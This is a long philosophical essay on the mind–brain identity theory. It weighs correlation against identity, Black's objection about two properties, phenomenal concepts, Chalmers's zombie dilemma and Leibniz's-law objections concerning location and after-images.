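The bars mean "the number of members of". E ∪ N contains everything in either set, and E ∩ N contains only what is in both. If every kind of experience is identical to its neural partner, the overlap is ten and the total is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10. If each experience merely accompanies its partner, the overlap is zero and the total is twenty. If the identity theory is true of the three kinds of pain on the list and false of everything else, the overlap is three and the total is seventeen. The researchers' pairings are the same in all three cases.

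A one-to-one pairing shows only that two sets are the same size, and Place says that equality of number is not identity. He imagines having four coins in his left trouser pocket and four in his right. He could pair them off with none left over, but he would still have eight coins.

The objector is right that a correlation, however good, does not by itself establish how many things there are. Suppose a dinner host lists six guests' first names with their surnames, then lists the six guests with their six chairs. In both lists every item has exactly one partner, but the first list covers six people and the second covers twelve things. If code numbers replaced the entries, nobody could tell from the pairs which list was which. The same is true of the lists for M and burning pain. More entries would make it more certain that the pairing holds, but they wouldn't show how many of the pairs are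 one thing described twice.

### Temperature, mass and weight

Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one quantity. To convert a Celsius reading C into a Fahrenheit reading F, multiply it by 1.8 and add 32:

F = 1.8C + 32

A healthy person's temperature is about 37 °C, or 98.6 °F. A nurse who wrote down both readings would have recorded one temperature twice, and it would be silly to ask how the 37 °C gives rise to the 98.6 °F.

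The scales also show how someone can misuse Leibniz's law. When the temperature rises from 10 °C to 20 °C, the Celsius number doubles, while the Fahrenheit number rises from 50 to 68, an increase of 36 per cent. The doubling is a property of the numbers and depends on where each scale puts its zero, so it would be a mistake to infer from it that the scales measure two quantities. Similarly, a neurologist may record the time of an event to the millisecond while a patient writes only "this morning" in a diary. We can't tell from this difference in precision whether they recorded the same event.

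The comparison favors the identity theorist, though, because people designed both scales to measure temperature and fixed the conversion by definition. Nobody designed introspection to measure neurons, so we can't assume that a report of pain and a recording from the brain measure the same quantity.

Mass and weight are an example less favorable to the identity theory. An object's mass is, roughly, the amount of matter in it, measured in kilograms. Its weight is the force of gravity on it, measured in newtons. At any one place, weight is mass multiplied by the local strength of gravity, which is about 9.8 newtons per kilogram on the Earth's surface and 1.62 on the Moon's.

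| Mass | Weight on Earth | Weight on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 49 N | 8.1 N |
| 10 kg | 98 N | 16.2 N |
| 20 kg | 196 N | 32.4 N |

Mass and weight are different quantities, although they correlate perfectly within a single laboratory on Earth. Doubling an object's mass there doubles its weight, and no object has one without the other, so a physicist who never left the building could easily conclude that "mass" and "weight" were two words for one quantity. But if you take a 10 kg object to the Moon, its weight falls from 98 newtons to about 16 while its mass stays the same. By Leibniz's law, they can't be the same quantity if one changes and the other doesn't.

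A beam balance compares an object with standard masses, while a spring scale measures how hard the object pulls on a spring. If someone on Earth marks the spring scale in kilograms, both instruments read 10 kg for a 10 kg object. On the Moon, the balance still reads 10 kg, but the spring scale reads about 1.65 kg. Their agreement on Earth depended on the strength of gravity, which nobody there had varied.

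So two models can match perfectly because they represent one quantity, or because they represent two quantities that vary together under local conditions. The mass–weight case also shows how one might find out which is true, by looking for conditions in which two quantities would no longer vary together, though it is hard to know when to stop looking.

### Whether perfect correlation is identity

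Boring claimed that a perfect correlation is an identity. His criterion, quoted in *Identity Theories*, is that two events are really one if they always occur together at the same time and in the same place. He also said that we should identify a sensation with a neural process if we found a correlation between them and had good reason to believe that it never failed.

Mass and weight do not strictly refute Boring, since their correlation fails on the Moon and so was never perfect. But they show how easily someone could think his criterion was met when it wasn't. Thousands of measurements in the same laboratory would have added nothing to the first few. A correlation between M and burning pain in healthy, waking volunteers might also fail under other conditions.

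But even a correlation that never failed might hold between two distinct events. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked about a metal ball that warms up while it is rotating. If the ball warmed whenever it rotated and never otherwise, the rotation and the warming would always occur at the same time and place, but one would be a change in the ball's orientation and the other a change in its temperature. Boring could reply that a ball *could* rotate without warming, so the correlation isn't perfect. But if he meant that the events must go together in every possible case, his criterion is much harder to satisfy, and no list of actual cases could show that anything satisfies it.

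Boring also had to leave place out of the criterion and rely on correlation in time alone because, as he admitted, psychologists of his time could not state the mind–body correlations in terms of place. But correlation in time does not establish identity, since two separate church clocks can always strike noon together.

Francis W. Irwin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, reviewed Boring's *The Physical Dimensions of Consciousness* when it came out and objected that Aristotle knew something about sensations and nothing about neural processes. This objection fails, as we have seen, because people can know a thing under one description and not another, and Irwin himself concedes that one can take it too far. He also quotes Boring as writing that we should not be satisfied until introspective and physiological data were so closely related "that we cannot distinguish the one from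 the other". Here Boring makes the objector's mistake in reverse, because he expects that if there is one event, the two kinds of data about it should eventually merge. They needn't, just as we can always distinguish a Celsius thermometer from a Fahrenheit one even when both measure the same temperature.

Place thought that explanation, rather than correlation, justifies an identity. We treat scientific and everyday observations as observations of the same event when the science, together with its background theory, directly explains the everyday observations. A motion of electric charges through the air produces the kind of light that makes people report a flash, so we call the flash of lightning a motion of charges. We don't treat observations of the moon's phases and the tide records in Place's example this way, because the moon affects the records only indirectly, by moving the sea that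 a person then measures with a pole.

Place's test is better than Boring's, but much depends on what "directly" means. M would explain why the patient says "it burns" if M is burning pain, but it would also do so indirectly if M causes the pain and the pain causes the patient to speak. To apply the test, we would have to know whether anything comes between M and the report. Physiologists could look for a gap in the path from M to the muscles of the tongue. If they found none, a separate pain would seem to play no part in causing the report. That would be a serious argument for identity, but it would no longer be an argument from correlation.

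### Asking how the brain produces experience

Many writers on consciousness ask how the brain "generates" experience or "gives rise to" it. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, Papineau argues that these verbs make sense only if experience is something separate from brain activity. Fire generates smoke, which is a different thing from fire, but sodium chloride doesn't generate salt, because it *is* salt. Papineau later applies the point to Chalmers, who had asked why and how physical processes in the brain "give rise to" conscious experience. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he thinks this wording presupposes that experience isn't physical, and adds that the books on his shelves do not give rise to his library.

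At least one researcher explicitly reads the verbs as Papineau says they must be read. In *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, Georgiev (2023) considers the view that the brain (Φ) produces the mind (Ψ), which he calls functionalism, though most philosophers use that word differently. He defines this view by two conditions, Φ → Ψ and Φ ≠ Ψ, and treats "generates", "creates" and "gives rise to" as equivalents of the arrow.

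Georgiev then shows that if classical physics is true, the brain would do the same things with or without experiences. Your pain would have no part in making you drop a hot pan. This is because the classical equations for the brain contain only physical quantities of the brain and its surroundings, so anyone who knew their present values could calculate every later state of the brain without mentioning Ψ. Georgiev avoids this conclusion by identifying the mind with the quantum state of the brain. Even setting the quantum physics aside, the problem began with Φ ≠ Ψ, which was part of the definition of "produces".

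Still, Papineau's point is about how people talk, and people talk loosely. A neuroscientist who says that the brain generates pain may only mean that pain depends on the brain. The verbs are also sometimes correct. Place wrote that the motion of charges "gives rise to" the visual stimulation that makes someone report lightning, and he was right, because that stimulation is a further event in the eye. If M causes pain, then "M gives rise to pain" is also correct. Papineau has shown that someone who accepts the identity should stop asking the question in these words, but this doesn't establish that the identity is true.

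Myin and Zahnoun (2018) give a stronger reply in *Reincarnating the Identity Theory*, where they argue that strict identity leaves nothing to explain about how the two items are related. We usually explain how X is related to Y by describing how X causes Y, which doesn't work if X is Y. Clark Kent is always wherever Superman turns up because they are the same man. If you ask why they are the same man, a good answer can only give you reasons to believe that they are. Similarly, the times and positions at which the morning star and the evening star appear help justify identifying both with Venus, but they don't make Venus identical to itself.

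The mass–weight example limits this reply. "How does mass give rise to weight?" has an answer, which is that a planet's gravity pulls on the mass. "How does 37 °C give rise to 98.6 °F?" has no answer because only one temperature is involved. The two questions have the same form, so nobody can dismiss the question about the brain because of its form alone. We first have to know whether it resembles the question about mass or the one about temperature. The questioner assumes there are two things and the identity theorist assumes there is one, but neither has justified the assumption.

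### What remains to be explained

Critics reply that calling something an identity doesn't make it intelligible. They say you can accept that pain is the activity of M and still want to know why M feels like anything. Papineau thinks that if you still ask this, you haven't really accepted the identity. Most people, including Papineau, find it almost impossible to believe that an urgent feeling is neurons firing. They still think of the feeling as something extra, so they keep asking why it is there. Nobody who fully accepted that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens would ask why the two were identical, though they might reasonably ask why he had two names.

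Papineau rejects the common alternative view that "M is pain" seems puzzling because nobody can deduce it from the physical facts alone. On that view, a chemist who knew enough physics could deduce that sodium chloride is white, crystalline and soluble in water, and conclude that it must be salt, but we don't pick out pain by a description of that kind. Papineau answers that many identities, such as "Cary Grant is Archie Leach" and "that dog is her pet", can't be deduced from physics and puzzle nobody. Nineteenth-century chemists didn't deduce the composition of salt from basic physics either. They found sodium chloride wherever they found salt, with some of the same causes and effects, and identified the two.

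This shows that some identities are underivable without being mysterious, but not that the mind–brain identity is one of them. *Papineau's Mind-Brain Identity*, another Closer To Truth article, reports Chalmers's objection that Papineau needs identities that could not have been otherwise and that nobody could deduce even from complete physical knowledge. Chalmers thinks there is little independent reason to believe in necessity of that kind. His side also replies to the film star example that if "Cary Grant" works like a description, such as "the man billed under that name", then a full account of who did what would let you deduce that he was Archie Leach. So the dispute depends on whether ordinary names pick out their bearers through hidden descriptions, and philosophers disagree about that.

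A footnote to the same article raises a plainer question that is harder to avoid. Why is only some neural activity identical with consciousness? An identity theorist can't reply that every identity is inexplicable, because the question is about what distinguishes some brain processes from others. We can explain why only some moving charges produce lightning. Charges move through both a thundercloud and a toaster's cable, but only those in the cloud force a path through the air and heat it until it glows. An identity theorist should want a similar account of why activity in M is painful while activity in the neurons that regulate breathing is not. The logic of identity allows such an account, but declaring an identity doesn't provide it.

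Myin and Zahnoun accept that it is still reasonable to ask why reality is such that anything is identical to experience, but they call this an existential question and say that science should not be expected to answer it. They may be right, although a property dualist will suspect that they have only renamed the problem.

They do explain why one event might persistently seem like two. We observe both the morning star and the evening star from outside, but we can *have* an experience as well as observe it. Studying a record of your pain is itself an experience, but a different one from the pain. Myin and Zahnoun compare trying to take both points of view at once with trying to see a Necker cube, the line drawing of a transparent box, in both of its orientations at once. A property dualist could accept all of this and still say that there are two properties as well as two points of view.

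Myin and Zahnoun identify experience with an organism's interaction with its surroundings, not with brain activity. On their view, feeling the softness of a sponge is identical to squeezing it, and the softness disappears if one squeezes too hard. They use the same logic of identity that Place and Smart used for the brain. If that logic removes the question of how M produces pain, it also removes the question of how squeezing produces softness. So we can't use it to decide which of the rival identities is true.

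### Neural, mental or neither

Identity is also symmetrical, so if pain is brain activity, that brain activity is pain. Myin and Zahnoun quote Davidson's remark that identifying mental events with physical ones "makes them no more physical than mental". This symmetry creates a difficulty for the word "physicalism", because it is unclear why the neural description should have any priority.

Dual-aspect monists hold that one underlying reality has a mental aspect and a physical aspect, neither of which is more basic. They can use the two-model objection to support their view. A person's temperature isn't Celsius or Fahrenheit in itself, and perhaps what we detect as neural activity and feel as pain is likewise neither neural nor mental in itself. Neutral monists similarly hold that the basic ingredients of reality are neither mental nor physical, and they try to construct both minds and bodies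 from them.

An event that we can truly describe both as neural activity and as pain is both. In the same way, Venus is both the morning star and the evening star, and a feverish patient's temperature is both 39 °C and 102.2 °F. The existence of two descriptions doesn't show that the event is neither, so a dual-aspect monist needs a further argument that both descriptions miss what the event is like in itself.

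Some neutral monists built their theory on a supposedly neutral "given", but Feigl objected that this given consists of items of immediate experience, which are mental.

Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell, avoids starting from experience. Papineau describes it as the view that the physical and the mental are both grounded in some more fundamental reality. Part of its appeal is that pains can still have effects, since they aren't additions to the physical world. According to Closer To Truth, Feigl's theory anticipated Russellian monism, and he was willing to call reality fundamentally qualitative, though not intrinsically mental.

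How far dual-aspect monism differs from Feigl's identity theory depends on what an aspect is. If aspects are only ways of describing or knowing about an event, a dual-aspect monist disagrees with Feigl about little more than the name. But if they are properties of the event, the two views conflict, because type identity allows only one property. Smart credited the philosopher Max Black with an objection meant to show that the identity theorist must accept two properties anyway.

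## Whether two descriptions require two properties

Smart put Black's objection third in his list of eight. In a footnote he called it the subtlest and the one he was least confident of having answered. A critic who uses it can accept everything identity theorists say about the morning star, and even that a burning pain and the activity of mechanism M are one event with two names, because the objection concerns how each name picks out the event.

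### The objection step by step

To learn that the morning star is the evening star was to learn that one planet has two properties, shining before sunrise and shining after sunset. Applied to pain, the reasoning goes like this:

1. It takes investigation to learn that burning pain is the activity of M.
2. So a person can understand both terms without knowing that they refer to one thing, which means that the terms pick it out in different ways.
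3. A term picks a thing out by way of some property of the thing, so two ways require two properties.
4. "The activity of M" works by way of physical properties, such as an effect on electrodes.
5. "Burning pain" works by way of how the thing feels.
6. How it feels is not a physical property.
7. So the thing has a non-physical property, even if the thing itself is a brain process.

Step 7 is property dualism, which type identity rules out. Under property dualism, there may be only one thing, but it has two properties. The reply to the two-model objection, that two models may represent one thing, therefore does not answer step 7.

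Two properties would not support dualism if both were physical. Venus, for example, has the properties of shining before sunrise and shining after sunset, and both are physical. The argument therefore needs step 6. In *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, Block gives two reasons for believing step 6 but rejects both.

One argument that two descriptions require two properties comes from the philosopher Stephen White. If "that feeling" refers to something by way of a physical property, a person who understands the phrase should be able to describe what it refers to in physical terms. But nobody can get from "that feeling" to a description of neurons just by understanding the words.

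The other reason is that the argument leads to a regress. Suppose an identity theorist says that the burning feel is a physical property of the brain. This new identity also takes investigation to learn, so the argument applies to it too and produces a further mental property that needs identifying with something physical. Block compares this to a borrower who can repay each loan only by taking out another.

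### Smart's topic-neutral reply

Smart denied step 5. He thought that people who report a yellowish-orange after-image are saying roughly that something is going on in them that is like what goes on when they are awake, with their eyes open and a well-lit orange in front of them. They don't mention a feel, or any other property that the process has in itself.

Smart held that people can report their experiences in language he called topic-neutral, a term he adapted from Ryle. If you overheard only the words "if", "and" and "because" from a conversation, you couldn't tell whether it was about geology or theology. Smart wanted words that are neutral between physicalism and dualism, such as "going on", "waxing" and "waning". He compared such reports to a man saying "someone is in the room". The man may be truly reporting the doctor's presence even if he has never heard of doctors. Likewise,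 a person can report a brain process as "something going on" without knowing that it is a brain process.

Polger points out that a neutral paraphrase proves little by itself. If after-images did have an immaterial orange quality, a dualist could also refer to it neutrally, as a property like the one that typically occurs when I see an orange. So Smart has to claim that ordinary reports of sensations are already neutral, not just that people could rephrase them neutrally, and Polger reads him as claiming this.

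Smart's reply works only if we can report that one thing is like another without being able to say in what respect, and Smart himself wasn't sure that we can. We seem to do this with faces when we notice that two cousins look alike but can't say how, though in that case we can see both faces. A dualist will say that a person with an after-image likewise notices the likeness because he is aware of how the after-image looks.

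Chalmers criticized the paraphrase in a 1996 book, as Smart reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If "something is going on" covers any process, it covers too much. My heart is beating both when I see an orange and when I have an after-image, but my report of the after-image is not about my heartbeat. If the phrase covers only experiences, the analysis depends on the word "experience", which still needs a neutral account.

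Smart answered that he meant what *typically* goes on when one sees an orange. This excludes the heartbeat, which goes on at all sorts of other times. But it doesn't exclude some of the early processing of signals from the eye. That processing is typical of seeing something orange, and the person is not reporting it either. Smart could say that he meant the typical process that the person is aware of, but then "aware" needs a neutral account as well.

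Other critics raised the same objection. According to *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties*, Smart had trouble answering them and so gave up the identity theory for a time, though he remained a materialist.

Block thinks the neutral reply works only for people who, like Lewis, define pain by its causal role, because the neutral properties are ones such as having typical causes and effects. Those people can legitimately deny step 5.

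The philosopher John Perry tried to keep the neutral reply without defining pain by its role. He suggested that a person picks out a sensation as the one she is attending to. Block replies that if we read "sensation" and "attending" neutrally, a creature with no experiences could have this concept too. The concept would then differ from the one in step 5, which a person has by feeling the pain.

### Whether a term needs a property

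Polger traces step 3 to an assumption that Place and Smart shared with many philosophers of their time, that the meaning of any term sets conditions a thing must satisfy for the term to apply. Many philosophers now reject this assumption, largely because of Kripke. Someone can use the name "Cicero" for Cicero because other speakers passed it down to her, even if she couldn't describe him well enough to pick him out.

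Block uses an example to argue against step 3. A man has learned the name "Paderewski" on two occasions and believes that it belongs to two people. He has forgotten where he heard it and remembers only that each Paderewski is famous. He would learn something if he were told that they are the same man. But he associates the same description with both uses of the name, so what he learns can't be that one man fits two descriptions. Block says that he has two "mental files" on one person.

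A defender of step 3 can still find two properties here, namely being the man the first file is about and being the man the second file is about. Block thinks nothing settles whether to count these. It matters little, because both are compatible with physicalism about Paderewski. The need for investigation can therefore show that there are two files, or two trivial properties, but it can't by itself show that there is a non-physical property. To show that, the critic has to rely on something special about how we think of pain.

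A newer version of Black's objection does not rely on step 3. Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue that if nobody could deduce the facts about sensations even from complete physical information, a theory that still identifies sensations with physical states resembles property dualism in what it leaves unexplained. Polger thinks the comparison is gratuitous. The theory denies that anyone can deduce descriptions of sensations from physical descriptions, but this is a claim about reasoning and does not add a property.

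Still, thinking about a pain isn't much like thinking about Paderewski. If you burn your hand and think "I hope *this* stops soon", you seem to be using the pain itself to think about it, rather than a mental file with a name on it.

### Block's reply and thin properties

Block takes that appearance at face value. He distinguishes two things that philosophers call a mode of presentation. The cognitive mode is roughly the word or idea the thinker uses. The metaphysical mode is the property of the object by which that word or idea picks it out. With "the evening star", the cognitive mode is something like the phrase and its meaning, and the metaphysical mode is the planet's property of shining in the evening. Block understands Black's objection to be about metaphysical modes.

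He then proposes that a feeling can represent itself in thought. When you think "this is the worst pain I have ever had", the pain occupies the place in the thought where a word would normally go, much as you might order curtains by stapling a piece of the cloth to the order form instead of describing it. When you remember the pain later, a faint image represents it in the same way. The property by which you pick out the pain is therefore the pain itself, considered as a kind of feeling. Since this introduces no new property, the regress never starts.

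This creates a small technical problem. A property is not normally a property of itself, so Block has to widen his definition of a metaphysical mode to include the thing referred to as well as its properties.

The neural term, by contrast, picks out the same activity by its effect on instruments. There are therefore two properties, as step 3 requires, but one is the feeling and the other is the feeling's effect on instruments. If the feeling is neural activity, both are physical. On this account, Black was right to count two properties, and the argument goes wrong at step 6.

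White's reason for step 6 was that a person who understands "that feeling" can't supply a physical description of it. Block answers with the phrase "that very wet thing", which someone might use to pick out a dog that has just climbed out of a river. The phrase picks out the dog by its property of being covered with water. This is the property of being covered with H₂O, a physical property that chemists can describe, but a person can use the phrase without having heard of hydrogen. So a property can be physical without seeming physical to the person using it to think about something.

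White's further argument depends on a distinction between thick properties, such as being water, which have a hidden nature, and thin ones, such as mathematical properties and causal roles, which don't. White holds that modes of presentation must be thin, because they explain how a person can rationally doubt that water is H₂O. The explanation lies in the aspect of water that the person knows about, not in its hidden chemistry. If White is right, the mode behind "pain" is either a causal role or a non-physical feel, and neither fits Block's view that feelings are both real and physical.

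Block replies that a "side" of a property is just another property, and that thin properties have sides too. For example, being caused by tacks and causing people to say "ouch" is a causal role, and being caused by tacks is one side of it. He also objects that the demand for thinness is too close to the conclusion. If we grant it, dualism follows for anyone who won't define pain by its causal role, so the demand needs its own argument.

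But a dualist can do without thin properties. She can grant that the property "pain" refers to has a hidden physical side, and say that her argument concerns only the apparent side, the hurting, which anyone in pain is aware of. If the hurting is distinct from the physical side, that is enough for her dualism, whatever else is true of the property.

Block's account implies that the hurting is the pain itself, not a side of it, and is therefore the neural activity. This is consistent, but it restates the identity claim, which a dualist won't accept without evidence. Her own claim that the hurting is distinct from anything physical needs evidence just as much. This stalemate is enough to defeat Black's objection if the objection was meant to prove that the identity theory leads to property dualism, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to believe the identity.

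### Phenomenal concepts, and why the identity seems false

Block's proposal belongs to a family of theories about phenomenal concepts, which are concepts of experiences that people get by having those experiences and attending to them. In 1990 the philosopher Brian Loar suggested that these concepts are recognitional. A hiker may learn to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany, while a botanist may have a scientific concept of the same plant. Neither could tell by reflection alone that the two concepts pick out one kind. The hiker's concept picks out the cactus by how it looks to her. Loar thought that concepts of experiences are unusual because they pick out an experience through the experience itself, with no separate appearance in between.

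In his earlier version, published in a 2002 book, Papineau compared phenomenal concepts with quotation. Just as a sentence about the word "cat" contains the word, he proposed, a thought about an experience contains the experience, or an imagined copy of it, in a frame such as "the experience: ...". He later criticized this view because someone who has just learned what it is like to see red can have the true thought "I am not having that experience now". She could hardly do so if every such thought had to contain the experience or an imagined copy.

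Papineau, in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, therefore starts again from ordinary perception. When you see an unfamiliar bird, your brain stores a sensory pattern, which he calls a template. The template becomes active when you see the bird again or imagine it, and you attach information to the template. What you are thinking about depends on the kind of information you carry from one occasion to the next. If you expect to find the same missing claw, you are thinking about that particular bird. If you expect the same diet in similar birds, you are thinking about the species. If you expect the thing to vanish when you shut your eyes and to go fuzzy when you are tired, you are thinking about your experience of the bird.

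On this theory, thinking about an experience normally activates the same template as having it, and so uses a version of the experience. Papineau believes this explains why mind–brain identities seem false. Thinking about the first half of the claim "the experience of seeing red is brain state B" may give you a trace of red, but thinking about the second half doesn't. It is then very natural to conclude that the words "brain state B" leave the experience out.

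Physical descriptions do leave out the experience in one sense, since using them doesn't produce any version of it. But they may still refer to it. Most thoughts don't contain what they are about, and one can think about measles without catching it. Papineau calls the mistake of concluding that physical descriptions can't refer to the experience the antipathetic fallacy. The name reverses John Ruskin's "pathetic fallacy", the habit of attributing feelings to things that have none, such as clouds and seas. In the antipathetic fallacy, people refuse to attribute feelings to the brain, which does have them.

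Papineau also thinks that philosophers misdescribe the intuition. In his view, most people simply feel that pain and its neural activity are two things, much as someone might believe that Cicero and Tully were different Romans. Philosophers often say instead that the two could have existed separately, as if they were identical only by luck.

Critics have tried to show that the theory predicts too much, according to Closer To Truth. Pär Sundström pointed out that people feel no resistance to some identities even though only one half of the statement brings on the experience. "This taste is the one my sister likes best" seems to be an example. Only its first half may bring a taste to mind, yet no one finds it incredible. Papineau agreed that this was a good point but not that it was decisive, since people may also imagine the experience while thinking about the second half. François Kammerer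 has since developed counterexamples meant to rule out that reply, and he concludes that the fallacy can't be the explanation.

The taste example suggests that a missing trace is not enough. The second half may also have to describe something we already think of as unlike a feeling, as neurons are. Papineau's explanation would then be weaker, because it would rest partly on a prior belief that neurons and feelings are different sorts of thing, which is close to what he set out to explain.

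If people would find the identity incredible whether or not it was true, their incredulity is not evidence against it. But even a successful explanation of that incredulity would not show that the identity is true, since a dualist could accept the whole theory of templates and still hold that the experiences are non-physical.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Many physicalists also hope to use phenomenal concepts to explain, in physical terms, why nobody can deduce facts about experience from facts about the brain. If they succeeded, we should expect the deduction to fail even in a purely physical world, and dualists could no longer use that failure to argue for dualism. According to Mabaquiao, in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and a Master Argument*, philosophers widely regard this as the most promising physicalist defence.

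Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that physicalists can't explain the gap by appealing to a special feature of phenomenal concepts, whatever that feature is. His argument uses zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experiences. The physicalists he is addressing think that zombies are impossible but admit that they are conceivable. Let C be the feature that is supposed to make phenomenal concepts special. For Papineau, C might be that thoughts about an experience use a version of that experience. Chalmers asks whether a zombie would have C.

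1. Either we can conceive of a zombie without C, or we can't.
2. If we can, then the physical facts don't explain C, for the same reason that they don't explain experience.
3. If we can't, then zombies have C as well. But zombies don't have our knowledge of experience, so C doesn't explain that knowledge.
4. So either the physical facts don't explain C, or C doesn't explain what we know about experience.

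Chalmers supports step 3 with Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. A zombie Mary who left a similar room might gain the ability to sort red things from green ones and come to think "I am in *this* state now". But Chalmers thinks the zombie would learn nothing comparable to what Mary learns, because it has no experience to learn about.

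Chalmers makes the same point by asking what an engineer should expect. Suppose she builds a system in which a neural state N becomes part of a larger representation, "that state: N". If she replaced N with a different state that does the same job, she would have no reason to expect any change in what the system knows about itself, so the design doesn't give the system knowledge of what N is like. If she instead assumed from the outset that N is an experience, the system might have that knowledge, but she would have assumed what she needed to explain. Chalmers thinks Papineau's account fails in the first way and Loar's in the second.

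Physicalists have several answers. The simplest is to accept that the physical facts don't explain C in the sense Chalmers requires. He regards this as their most reasonable reply, and he says that his dilemma doesn't show physicalism to be false. A physicalist who already accepts that pain is M activity, though she can't deduce it, can likewise accept an identity for C that she can't deduce. But then phenomenal concepts give her no new reason to be a physicalist.

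A bolder answer is that zombies know as much as we do. Katalin Balog suggests that a zombie's word "consciousness" would refer to one of its brain states, so a zombie who said "I am conscious" would be telling the truth. Zombie Mary would then learn something real about a state that plays the role in her life that seeing red plays in ours. Chalmers replies by imagining two zombies who argue about whether they are conscious in a sense that goes beyond how they function. He finds it plausible that the zombie who denies this is right, though a human who denied it would be wrong. His judgement is natural, but it is about what a zombie's words mean, and Balog has a different theory of their meaning.

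Murillo-Lara raises a different objection to step 3. Zombies lack a kind of mental state that we have. If a being must have all our psychological attributes to share our knowledge of experience, a zombie fails simply because it is a zombie. We then can't infer from its failure whether C explains our knowledge in beings who do have experiences. Similarly, a thermometer can explain how people know the temperature of a bath, even though someone with a thermometer and no bath has no such knowledge.

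Chalmers could say that an explanation from physical facts has to work without assuming that there is a bath. That demand is reasonable if the physicalist has promised to explain experience from scratch, but less so if she has promised only to explain why we can't tell from two concepts of one thing that they refer to the same thing.

Other physicalists reject the link between conceiving and explaining, on which steps 2 and 3 both depend. Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even explaining water in terms of H₂O doesn't let us deduce the facts about water without further observation. If ordinary science can explain things without such deduction, our ability to conceive of the physical facts without C is no special problem. Chalmers disagrees about water, and adds that if this answer succeeds, it resolves the original puzzle about experience equally well, without any need for phenomenal concepts.

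In *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet defend the use of phenomenal concepts. They accept that someone with any amount of physical information can still think that all of it might be true while *this* feel was absent. They hold that the feel could still be physical, because such thoughts come from the kind of concept used.

Block's reply to Black can survive the dilemma because Block only has to describe a way in which "pain" and a neural term could refer to one physical property and still leave something to discover. He doesn't have to explain experience, or even phenomenal concepts, in physical terms. Chalmers himself thinks phenomenal concepts may contain the experiences they refer to, though he doesn't think the experiences are physical.

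### Which premise each side must reject

Which step of Black's argument an identity theorist should deny depends on what she thinks "pain" means. If she defines pain by its causal role, she should deny step 5. If she thinks that pain is a way of feeling, denying step 3 will not help her much, because she has to admit that the feeling has something to do with how we think of it. She has to deny step 6 and say that how a pain feels is a kind of neural activity, even though nobody can tell this by feeling the pain.

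The identity theorist can answer Chalmers by denying that zombies would know less than we do, or by denying that a feature is unexplained whenever we can conceive of it as missing. Otherwise she has to accept his conclusion and defend the identity on other grounds.

A dualist who wants to keep step 6 has to reject Block's claim that a feeling could present itself and still have a hidden physical nature. She therefore needs a principle about how much a person learns about an experience by having it. Philip Goff, for example, argues that phenomenal concepts reveal the nature of what they refer to. If they reveal the whole nature of pain, then pain isn't neural activity, because people learn nothing about neurons by being in pain. Papineau asks why introspection should be guaranteed to reveal all the necessary properties of an experience. We don't expect this of sight, which shows us water without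 showing us hydrogen. Goff's side can answer that water has an appearance distinct from itself and pain doesn't, since anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. But this shows only that we can't have the feeling without the pain. Goff's side would also have to show that we learn everything about the feeling's nature by having it.

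## Looking for something true of the experience but not of the brain state

Leibniz's law gives a dualist a way to attack the identity theory without any theory of how words refer. As *Mind-Body Identity and Irreducible Properties* observes, most objections to the theory have this form, sometimes with burning pain and the activity of mechanism M the other way round:

1. Burning pain has property F.
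2. The activity of M does not have F.
3. Identical things have all their properties in common.
4. So burning pain is not the activity of M.

Identity theorists accept line 3, which is the law. For each F that a critic proposes, the theorists have to show that pain doesn't have F, that M activity has F too, or that F isn't a property of the event.

### Location

Somebody who stubs a toe feels a pain in the toe, but M is in the head. If "in the toe" locates the pain the way "in the drawer" locates a spoon, then the pain and the M activity are in different places, so they are two things.

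But the phrase "in the foot" probably tells us where something seems to be wrong, not where the experience happens. Armstrong, as Smart explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regarded bodily sensations as perceptions of the body, and perceptions can be mistaken. A person who has lost a foot may still have a pain "in the foot". Similarly, when a sailor sees a ship on the horizon, her seeing it doesn't happen on the horizon.

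According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Nagel suggested in 1965 that we identify my having a sensation with my body's being in a certain physical state, since both go on wherever I am. This removes the mismatch in location, but only by describing location so coarsely that my digestion has the same one.

A related objection is that a movement of molecules in the brain can be swift or circular, but calling the experience of seeing yellow circular sounds like nonsense. Smart replied that nobody has yet given a meaning to describing experiences this way, but that people could adopt a convention that gave it one. It would once have sounded just as odd to say that a flash of lightning carried thirty thousand amperes.

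### The green after-image

If you stare at a red square for half a minute and then look at a white wall, you will see a greenish after-image. Nothing on the wall is green, and a surgeon who looked into your brain would find nothing green there either. A critic can argue that the after-image is green and no brain process is green, so the after-image is not a brain process.

Place rejected the first premise, which he traced to a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy. This is the assumption that someone who describes how things look, sound or feel is describing the literal properties of objects on "a peculiar sort of internal cinema or television screen". On this assumption, a green after-image has to be a green object, and since physics includes no such object, it must be non-physical.

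Place thought that the picture reverses the order in which we learn to describe things. A child learns "green" from grass and lettuce, and only later learns to say that something merely looks green. When she reports a green after-image, she is saying that she is having the sort of experience she normally has when looking at a green patch of light. "Green" describes the patch she would normally be looking at, so her experience need not be green, just as her experience of a large field need not be large.

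Place was criticizing a passage by the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who traced sunlight through the eye to the cortex but could not account for the bright disc that a person sees. Place argued that there is no inner disc to account for, and that a physiologist has to explain why the person describes things as she does. If a stationary light seems to her to move, the physiologist need only show that her brain is undergoing the sort of process that normally occurs when she watches a moving light.

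Smart likewise denied that after-images are things. He identified the experience of having one with a brain process. He later compared after-images with the average plumber, who may have 1.8 children even though no such person exists. Allan (2016), in *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory: A Critical Appraisal*, adds that "a red sensation" is a loose way of saying "a sensation of redness". We don't have a second set of colour receptors for seeing what colour our sensations are.

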